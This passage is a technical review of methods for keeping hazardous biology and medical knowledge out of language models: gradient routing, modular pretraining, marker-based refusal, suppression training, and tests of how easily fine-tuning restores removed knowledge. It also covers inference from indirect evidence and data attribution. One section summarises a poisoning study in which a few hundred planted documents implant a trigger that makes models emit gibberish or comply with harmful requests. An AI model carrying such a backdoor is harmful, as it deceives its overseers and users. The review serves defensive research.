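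### Storing knowledge in removable parameters

Training on a document normally changes nearly all of a model's parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing which parameters each document can change. The model makes its predictions as usual, but when the training software computes the gradient, it multiplies parts of the calculation by a mask. The mask is usually made of ones, which let the update through to that part of the network, and zeros, which block it.

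To remove a skill, they used the masks in three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers before training.
2. Train on the whole corpus, but send the updates from chosen words in the flagged text mainly to the extra neurons.
3. Delete the extra neurons after training, then briefly fine-tune the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

The first test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the one-fifth of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out gave the result that was hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

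### Absorption

Routing beats filtering when some labels are missing, even though both methods use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which the removable neurons also take up knowledge from unflagged text.

Training on the flagged text first makes the removable neurons encode general information about the subject. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unflagged document on the same subject, and they help it predict the words. The model therefore makes smaller errors, which produce smaller updates to the rest of the network.

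As an invented example, suppose the model gives the right word in an unflagged virology article a probability of 10% without the removable neurons and 80% with them. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for that word is p − 1, where p is the word's probability. With the neurons, the size of the slope therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the signal for changing the other parameters is less than a quarter as strong.

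In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the same position was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They found no such absorption in an older design that gives each subject its own removable module and sends only labelled text through it. Because unlabelled text never reached the module, the module could not reduce the errors on that text.

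They also tried the method on virology in a model of 700 million parameters, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons broke the model, raising its loss on ordinary web text even more than its loss on the WMDP biology papers. After a brief repair and retraining on two of the papers, the loss on such papers was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. However, retraining on only two papers is a very mild attempt to restore the lost knowledge.

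### Results when the labels are incomplete

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each layer as removable parameters, and treats text in one of three ways.

| Text | Parameters used for predictions | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | All | Removable ones only |
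| Confidently harmless | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

Training on harmless text with the removable parameters switched off prepares the model to work without them. SGTM also completes the gradient calculation before it blocks any updates. The earlier method interrupted the calculation, which disturbed the updates to other layers and let some of the flagged text's influence through.

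Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. This let them hide a known share of the labels and measure how much the remaining parameters learned from the unlabelled Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

The researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, and this share is the leakage. With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns from any text the filter misses just as an ordinary model would. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64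 million parameters.

Spanish is an easy case, since it shares far fewer words with English than hazardous biology does with harmless biology. The evidence that absorption is the cause is also incomplete. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger updates in the removable parameters than English text did, as the theory predicts, but the two languages produced updates of similar size in the other parameters. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates, which they did not measure, also matters.

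Their test on English Wikipedia was more realistic. They trained models of 254 million parameters and tried to remove biology using Wikipedia's topic labels. Articles on other topics also contain some biology, so the labels missed part of it. One filter removed only the biology articles, while a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the share of training compute an ordinary model could do without and still match each model's loss.

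| Knowledge tested | Biology filter | Stricter filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more text about other subjects. A figure of 95% means a twentyfold compute slowdown, and 99% means a hundredfold one. SGTM removed more biology than either filter, but it harmed performance on related subjects much more than the simple biology filter did. Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM had the higher biology loss whenever they compared models with equal loss on related subjects. That is a fair comparison of the methods, but a developer choosing between the finished models would still have to accept worse performance in medicine and chemistry to get the extra removal.

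Restoring the knowledge took about as much training after routing as after filtering. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the unfiltered model's loss, as did the model trained with the stricter filter. The model trained with the biology filter needed 85 million, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million.

### Several versions from one training run

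Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues applied the idea to subjects closer to real hazards in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method, GRAM, gives a model a core and several small modules, each for one sensitive subject. In their main test, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A company could switch on the virology module for verified researchers and leave it off for everyone else. This would provide the separate versions O'Brien proposed in his reply to Wei, without a second pretraining run.

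With complete labels, GRAM removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With half of the labels missing, GRAM removed more. The filtered model then knew as much about the targeted subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. This is evidence for absorption on real technical text. But a model that is 60% of the way through training has still learned a great deal, so a developer could not rely on GRAM to make up for a classifier that misses half of the hazardous text.

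Making one model serve both purposes also involves a trade-off. Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model was already poor at biology before they deleted the removable parameters, with a compute penalty of 85%. Loosening the masks reduced this penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. GRAM partly avoids this trade-off by sometimes letting flagged text update the core.

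Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would mix the separated knowledge back together. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate two skills that depend on much of the same knowledge.

### Tying hazardous answers to a marker

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the hazardous knowledge in the model and try to control when it appears. Their method, Token Inoculation, builds on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for an unwanted behaviour during training. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the request, and shows less of it when nobody asks. Token Inoculation uses a special token in place of the request:

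1. Score each sentence in the biology forget set of WMDP by whether its wording is closer to laboratory manipulation of organisms or to clinical medicine. Put the marker before the sentences that score highest, about 40% of them.
2. Continue pretraining an existing model on the marked papers, mixed with encyclopedia articles. The marker itself doesn't count towards the loss, so the model does not learn to write it.
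3. Fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker and the answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker. Mix in about 7,000 ordinary examples.
4. Leave the marker out when the public uses the model, so that it refuses by default.

The scoring is crude and can mark text that poses little danger. In one of the paper's examples, a marked sentence explains which immune cells keep the Epstein–Barr virus under control.

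The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The MMLU average in the table covers biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Method | WMDP biology | Average MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the hazardous answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

A score of 17.9% is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so it measures how often the model answers rather than what it knows. In a later test in chat format, the model scored 80.4% on WMDP biology when the researchers supplied the marker.

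The MMLU average also hides most of the harm to neighbouring knowledge, because questions on subjects outside science greatly outnumber those on biology and virology. With Token Inoculation, the model wrongly refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, or 20%. It refused 30% of them when it had to write its own answers and 25% in the chat format, where it also refused 20% of school and college biology questions. After refusal training without the hazardous answers, the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, but even the 20% refusal rate with Token Inoculation would irritate a virology student.

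Token Inoculation did better than RMU when the models wrote free-form answers to the WMDP questions. At least one of three language-model judges found dangerous details in 6.9% of Token Inoculation's answers, compared with 13.8% of RMU's and 45.0% of the original model's. RMU made the model answer wrongly instead of refusing, and a wrong answer can still contain such details.

All of this assumes that users don't have access to the model's parameters. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, typing the marker into a question did not help users, because the model then refused slightly more often. But someone running their own copy controls the whole input and can fine-tune the model, and Lee and colleagues say their method offers no protection against them. An open-weight model released with this method would still contain the entire hazardous skill.

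### Whether refusal requires knowledge

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it has to refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the marked training questions from 30% to 100%, while the refusal examples stayed the same. They then measured how selective each model was:

refusal selectivity = 1 − (share of MMLU questions refused / share of WMDP questions refused)

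A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only WMDP questions scores 1. Across 24 training runs, models that answered more WMDP questions correctly with the marker also tended to be more selective without it (rank correlation 0.54).

This is reasonable evidence that the quality of the hazardous answers in training matters. It is weaker evidence that knowledge itself matters, because all the models started with some. They came from a model that had scored 79.2% on WMDP biology, and training on wrong answers might have made refusals less precise for another reason, such as weakening the link between the marker and the subject. The model with plain refusal training started with the same knowledge and still refused more than half of the virology questions, so knowledge alone was not enough to make refusals precise. The paired training on answers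 and refusals probably accounts for much of the precision.

Rathi and Radford's model, trained with medical words removed, learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered model did. But it only had to tell health questions from ordinary requests, which is easier than telling hazardous virology from harmless virology, so this result does not contradict Lee and colleagues' findings. Knowledge of a subject probably helps a model separate hazardous questions from harmless ones within it, but does not seem necessary for refusing the whole subject. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with a filtered model, which would have been the most direct test of their claim. A filtered model may also not need to refuse as precisely. If it lacks the hazardous facts, the developer can let it attempt every virology question and accept that its answers to the dangerous ones will mostly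 be wrong, although wrong answers can carry some risk too.

### Training against the flagged text

Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER for open-weight models. They used medicine as the forget set, as Rathi and Radford had, and trained models on educational web pages. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the documents by how medical they look, and remove the highest-ranked ones until they make up 20% of the corpus's tokens.
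2. Keep the top quarter of the removed text, which is the most clearly medical, as material to train against.
3. Pretrain on the remaining 80% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the medical text.

Leaving out the adjustments that the training software makes to each step, the two kinds of update are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(remaining text, θ)

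suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η ∇L(medical text, θ)

The constant c makes the suppression steps larger than the ordinary ones. It was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

A suppression step raises the loss on any other text q by roughly c × η × ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ ∇L(medical text, θ). TracIn uses the same product of gradients to estimate influence, so the step raises the loss most on text that medical documents would have helped the model predict. Biology text is an obvious example. The ordinary training steps between suppression steps can repair the damage to biology because the remaining corpus still covers it, but that corpus contains little medical text from which the model could relearn medicine.

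Training software also keeps running averages of past gradients to decide the size and direction of each step. DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi used one shared set for both kinds in a model of 113 million parameters, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 with separate sets, and the model was no harder to restore.

The next table gives results for the models with about one billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher each model's loss on the correct exam answers was than the unfiltered model's. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring the loss on unseen medical papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

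| Method | Medical answers | Biology answers | Other subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took about 20 times as much text with DETER as with document filtering alone. DETER harmed biology performance about a third more than document filtering did, but clearly less than the other two methods. Its recovery advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. Its biology performance also improved with size, from the worst of the four methods in the smallest models, though part of that improvement may come from the weaker suppression in the largest model.

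Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and the attack succeeded against every method. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on the largest models to 16 million tokens. By the end, DETER still had a higher loss on medical answers than document filtering, but no longer had an advantage over token filtering. They pretrained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

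DETER also makes a classifier's false positives more harmful. A filter that wrongly flags a biology paper only removes it from the training data, whereas DETER may train the model to predict the paper badly. In a test on labelled documents, about 6% of those that met the standard for suppression were not medical.

### Why the recovery budgets differ so much

In this study, 0.10 million tokens undid document filtering. That seems hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues' figure for their biology filter lies between the two.

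| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biothreat knowledge | Medicine | Biology |
| Filter | Up to 8.4% of pretraining documents | 20% of tokens | 3.7% of tokens |
| Model size | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion | 254 million |
| Fine-tuning text | Papers behind the WMDP questions | Medical papers | Wikipedia, half of it biology |
| Measure | Correct answers on WMDP | Loss on medical papers | Loss on biology articles |
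| Finishing line | None; compared with the unfiltered model after a fixed budget | Unfiltered model's loss | Unfiltered model's loss |
| Tokens on the subject | Still behind after 305 million | 0.10 million | 85 million |

Model size and filter strictness don't explain the difference between the first two columns. Larger models usually learn more from the same amount of text, and a filter that removes less should be easier to undo. Both are reasons to expect O'Brien and colleagues' models to recover sooner. The subject might matter, since WMDP tests specialised facts, but the attack used the papers that the questions were based on.

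The measure and the recovery threshold explain much more. Glarou and Jaggi's filter had raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.21, so the model had little to recover. It could recover much of that by learning the papers' style, and it reached the threshold in two or three training steps.

Glarou and Jaggi tested whether this recovery restored medical knowledge in models of up to 521 million parameters. Before the attack, the largest filtered model's loss on medical exam answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. Once the attack had brought the filtered model's loss on medical papers down to the target, the gap on exam answers was 1.54. The attack had not made the model any better at the exams, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' attack had to restore correct answers.

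Shilov and colleagues also measured recovery by loss, but their filtered model had already learned Wikipedia's style from articles on other subjects. It had to learn biology to close the gap, which took about three-fifths as many tokens as the original corpus's biology articles contained. Measuring recovery by loss can therefore be a demanding test if the fine-tuning text differs from the rest of the corpus mainly in subject.

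The strength of the attacks may explain some of the remaining difference. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate, the size of each training step, that restored each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate, so a better-tuned attack might have needed fewer than 305 million tokens to reach the same result. The two amounts of training do not contradict each other, but neither shows how much training it would take to restore a practical hazardous skill.

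The exam results suggest that DETER's advantage in recovery was not mostly about style, although it was measured by the same loss on medical papers and so could in principle have been. At 521 million parameters, the DETER model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text during the attack as the filtered model to reach the target loss. Even then, it did worse on the exams than the filtered model, and its loss on medical answers was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's.

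## Whether larger models fill the gaps that filtering leaves, 2024 to 2026

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters, while companies now release open-weight models with hundreds of billions. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but that trend might not continue. No filter catches everything, and a larger model usually learns more from each document, so it might learn the skill from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. A larger model might also infer a removed fact from harmless documents that together imply it.

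### Inferring a fact from indirect evidence

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) argues that a model may learn a dangerous fact even if a developer removes every document that states it. Other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, may still contain evidence for the fact, and knowing it would help the model predict them. The developer would find it hard to notice that the model had learned the fact, because it appears nowhere in the corpus and the model can use it without stating it.

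They tested the idea with harmless facts. In one task, they gave five large cities made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 statements about the distance or direction between one of the renamed cities and a known city. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not guess the answer from a nearby city. They then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any distances.

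The ten fine-tuned models gave the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about local food, giving the right dish a probability of 57% when the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling distances when asked.

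Models did worse on harder tasks. After training on the inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names, GPT-3.5 could usually write down a simple function such as x + 14, but it struggled with ones that combined multiplication and addition. When it had to apply two of the functions in succession, it beat the baseline by only 6%. In another task, two unnamed functions produced the data. The models learned to predict the data almost perfectly but were poor at picking out the two functions.

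Rebuilding a removed fact is probably harder than identifying Paris. The models already knew a lot about Paris and only had to attach a new name to it, whereas a filter removes knowledge that a model may not have in any other form. (The models did also learn less familiar functions, such as x + 883.) They also had an unusual amount of evidence. Three exact distances are enough in principle to fix a point on the globe, but the models trained on about 5,000 statements per city, with no unrelated text mixed in. In a real corpus, the clues to a hazardous fact would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

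Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects. Current models are far more capable, so the 2024 models' failures are weak evidence about what they can do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, but the two models may differ in more than size.

### Learning to act from a description

A filter might remove examples of a task but leave descriptions of it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn to do something from a description alone. They fine-tuned models on facts about seven invented chatbots, such as that one called Pangolin answers in German, but showed them none of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the models to reply as Pangolin.

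When the training data repeated each chatbot description 300 times in the same words, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did the right task at most 6% of the time. The original model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. When a model had to combine one document about who made a chatbot with another about what the chatbot did, the best score was 9%. Accuracy improved with size in both model families tested. Small models could repeat the descriptions as well as large ones but were worse at acting on them.

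These results suggest that a filter could help even if it misses a few statements of a fact, because a model may be unable to use a fact that appears in only one wording in its training data. However, GPT-3 could already write German, and the descriptions specified when to use that ability, so the experiment doesn't show that a description can teach a new one.

Later studies found that models can generalise well beyond narrow training data. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code could describe their own code as insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were from the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studied how models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about behaviour. But these models mostly picked up a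 style or a role, and none had to work out a technical fact that a filter had removed from pretraining.

### Translation without translated text

Translation is a better test, because researchers can remove a language from a corpus and measure the skill that remains. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

GPT-2 learned to translate French poorly from the little French left in its training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues had removed non-English web pages, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Some of the French phrases came with an English translation. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. From English into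 French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score into English to GPT-2's strong command of the language.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of model size directly. The researchers trained two small versions of PaLM, a Google model, and removed foreign text from the training data in stages, replacing it so that the amount of training stayed the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translating into English from languages that were common in the original data.

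| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translated passages (0.5% of the data) | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any text that mixes languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The small model lost most of its skill without the translated passages, and nearly all of it when only English remained. With only English, the larger model kept 72% of its score and did better than the small model trained on everything. Since the larger model used about eight times as much compute, its compute slowdown, the measure Rathi and Radford used for medicine, was less than eightfold. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold in their largest models, though they measured it by loss, not task performance.

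This is the strongest evidence that larger models fill gaps better, but the recovery was uneven. The English-only model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it learned from these languages' resemblance to English and from foreign text that the language detector missed. It was much worse at translating out of English. With five examples in the prompt, its score on another scale fell from 47.7 to 25.8.

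A more recent experiment found no such recovery in a small model. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and one other language. Removing the 2% of documents that contained both languages lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8, but changed scores on understanding and reasoning by at most 4%. Restoring only the documents with matching translations, about 0.3% of the corpus, brought the translation score back to 20.2. Restoring the much more common documents that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4. The researchers did not train a larger model, so the result is compatible with Briakou and colleagues' finding.

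If hazardous subjects behave like languages, a large model would most easily recover the parts that resemble the remaining training data, such as the biology that a dangerous pathogen shares with its harmless relatives. But a translation with a few wrong words still gets a fairly good BLEU score, while a laboratory procedure with one wrong step may not work at all. Translation scores may therefore overstate how much of a practical skill would return.

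### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many documents an attacker must plant in a corpus to change a model's behaviour. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, half on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

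The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the harmless data a hundredfold.

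If skills worked this way, a filter's accuracy would be a misleading measure of its success. A filter that catches 99% of hazardous documents would miss 100 in a corpus that contains 10,000 of them, and 2,000 in a similar corpus twenty times as large. Developers usually train larger models on larger corpora, so the same filter would protect those models less well.

However, a trigger is much easier to learn than a skill. Every planted document teaches the same simple association, presumably little in the clean text contradicts it, and a model needs no new knowledge to write gibberish. A hazardous skill depends on many facts and methods. If a filter misses 250 papers on 250 different points, the model gets only one document for each point, and Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that a model often needs more than one wording to learn a fact. The attacker also writes every planted document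 to have an effect, whereas only some of the documents that a filter misses are useful. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

What a model learns from a few documents can also fade. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that translation skill learned from paired text at the start of training disappeared completely once the paired text ran out. A hazardous document seen early in pretraining may therefore have little effect on the finished model, unless related text keeps reinforcing what the model learned from it.

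### When the best quality filter is none

Developers filter web text mainly for quality rather than safety. They remove spam, broken pages and repetitive text because they expect a model to learn more from what remains. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a model still learns more from filtered text when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

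They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five common filters to them. The mildest kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest 2.1%. They then trained models of between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on the samples, often for many passes. They compared datasets by the best result that any model could get from them:

best loss for dataset D = minimum, over model size M and training steps N, of loss(D, M, N)

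They measured this loss mainly on three collections of cleaner text, including educational web pages. On samples of 670 million tokens, the smallest model did better with most of the filters than with none. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any filtered version. The filtered datasets were smaller, so models repeated them more often and gained less from each further pass.

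Even deliberately bad text did little lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, and the 330-million-parameter model ended up better than it did without them, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the real text by eight to one. They expected the model to benefit even at that ratio with more training. Shuffling still leaves related words close together, such as "Paris" and "France" on a page about France. The researchers suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model doesn't have enough capacity to do this. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model.

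The result for the whole archive, which has 240 trillion tokens, is extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat text selected by one standard filter once training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest pretraining run they knew of. They expect filtering to remain useful when compute is limited.

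This suggests that when developers try to filter out a hazardous skill, removing harmless text by mistake will do increasing damage to the model. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the text they removed by repeating other text or adding new text, and saw little damage. A developer that already trains on nearly all available text has less new text to add, and each further pass over the same text helps less. A wrongly removed virology paper is also much more useful than a page of shuffled words. But hazard filters usually remove less than a tenth of the text, whereas the quality filters removed between half and 98%. The damage would mainly be to knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which Mohri and colleagues did not measure separately.

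Their findings are not evidence that filtering fails to remove hazardous skills, because a quality filter is meant to improve the model, while a hazard filter is meant to make it worse at one subject. A large model can learn to keep spam from affecting its other predictions, but nothing in training would lead it to treat an accurate paper on a pathogen the same way. If anything, a model that benefits from shuffled pages might also learn something from garbled or partial hazardous text that a filter missed.

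### Which predictions researchers have tested

The results about scale come from different subjects and measures, and some of them point in opposite directions.

| Prediction | Largest models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering medical text has more effect on larger models | 1.8 billion parameters | Supported |
| Larger models keep more translation skill when foreign text is missing | 8 billion | Supported, but only two sizes |
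| A near-constant number of documents can plant a trigger | 13 billion | Supported for simple behaviours |
| Unfiltered web text is best with enough compute | 7 billion | Supported on small samples; extrapolated to the whole archive |
| Larger models infer more from indirect evidence | GPT-4, size undisclosed | GPT-4 did better, perhaps for other reasons |
| Larger models rebuild a hazardous skill after filtering | None | Open |

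Scale may affect medicine and translation differently because the English-only model was still trained on a lot of text that resembled the missing languages, while a token filter removes most of the vocabulary of medicine. If so, the effect of scale would depend on how much related material a filter leaves behind. Filters for weapons knowledge leave a lot of related material because they are designed to spare ordinary biology.

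In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that passes a filter, how much of that text it would take, and whether filtering out one subject weakens a model's abilities in another. They cite a 2025 finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, an OpenAI model much larger than those in the controlled experiments. But developers rarely report how much text they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering failed because the model was too capable or because the filter was poor.

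Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model without background knowledge of a subject might be worse at finding and using text about it, since human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Wei's expectation that filtering will matter less once models can look things up depends partly on how well they can do so without that background knowledge.

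## Tracing biosecurity knowledge by its measured effect, 2025 to 2026

O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter removed more than 40 million documents, and nobody knows which of them gave the unfiltered model hazardous knowledge. Influence functions could help narrow down the documents, but they are poor at predicting the effects of retraining. Newer methods track the effect of each piece of data through the training run. In 2026, a team mostly from EleutherAI applied the most accurate of these methods to biosecurity text.

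### Following data through a training run

Each training example i gets a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and a weight of 0 removes the example. If everything random about training stays fixed, including the order of the data, the weights alone determine the trained model and its loss on the query, written f(w).

The slope ∂f/∂wᵢ describes how the query's loss would change if example i counted slightly more. Removing a set S of examples should therefore change the loss by about

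−Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, added over the examples in S

Koh and Liang's influence function estimates the same slopes, but it assumes that training has settled at a minimum. Unrolled differentiation calculates them through the steps that training actually took. If each step uses one example and has size η, the slope for the example used at step k is

∂f/∂wₖ = −η × ∇L(q, final θ)ᵀ × [(I − ηH) for every later step] × ∇L(zₖ, θₖ)

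The rightmost factor is the example's gradient when the model trained on it, and ∇L(q, final θ) is the query's gradient at the end of training. The factors between them, which TracIn omits, describe how later steps altered the change that the example made. H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the loss at each of those steps, and I is the identity matrix. In directions where the loss curves steeply, training on later examples pulls the parameters back and removes most of the change.

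Suppose the one-parameter model from the earlier example starts at θ = 0 and trains once on each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, in that order, moving halfway to the number each time. It finishes at 6.06, and each step halves what remains of the effect of earlier steps.

| Number | Movement when the model trained on it | Share left at the end | Effect on the final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/8 | 0.06 |
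| 2 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1/2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 3.94 | All | 3.94 |

Removing any one of the numbers and retraining lowers the final θ by exactly the amount in the last column, though in a neural network the match would be approximate. The number 1 has little effect partly because it came first, but an ordinary influence function ignores the order of the data.

### MAGIC

The calculation runs backwards from the finished model and requires the model's state at every training step. Saving them all is impractical. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each state consists of the parameters and the two running averages that the usual training software keeps for each one, which together take 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A run of 1,024 steps would fill 86 terabytes.

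*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes REPLAY, an algorithm that reduces the storage by saving a few states and repeating parts of the training run to recover the others when needed. If REPLAY repeatedly splits a run of T steps into k segments, it stores roughly k × logₖ(T) states and performs the training steps 1 + logₖ(T) times. With 1,024 steps and 32 segments, it stores about 64 states and performs three times the training steps.

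In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY to calculate the slopes for all training examples at once. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model, on instruction data, then removed random 1% subsets and retrained. MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by at least an order of magnitude. A developer could therefore use MAGIC to estimate how much removing data would weaken a skill, as well as which removals would weaken it most.

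The predictions got worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, because MAGIC still assumes the effect of the data weights is linear. MAGIC also describes a single training run, while the counterfactual definition of influence averages over random starting values and data orders. A developer planning a new model would therefore have to repeat the calculation for several runs.

MAGIC also requires small changes to the weights to have orderly effects on training, and in standard training they often don't. Engstrom and colleagues found that the slopes were frequently infinite, and fixed this by modifying the training procedure. Another solution is to start the attribution a few hundred steps into training, but then the earliest data get no scores.

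### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed SOURCE, an approximation that needs less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. The many factors for single steps then reduce to a formula that needs only a handful of checkpoints.

Suppose a segment has K steps of size η, and the loss has curvature σ in some direction. The influence function multiplies an example's gradient in that direction by 1/σ. SOURCE multiplies it by

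(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

Each later segment shrinks the result by a factor of exp(−ηKσ). With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the figures are:

| Curvature σ | Influence function | SOURCE | Share left after another such segment |
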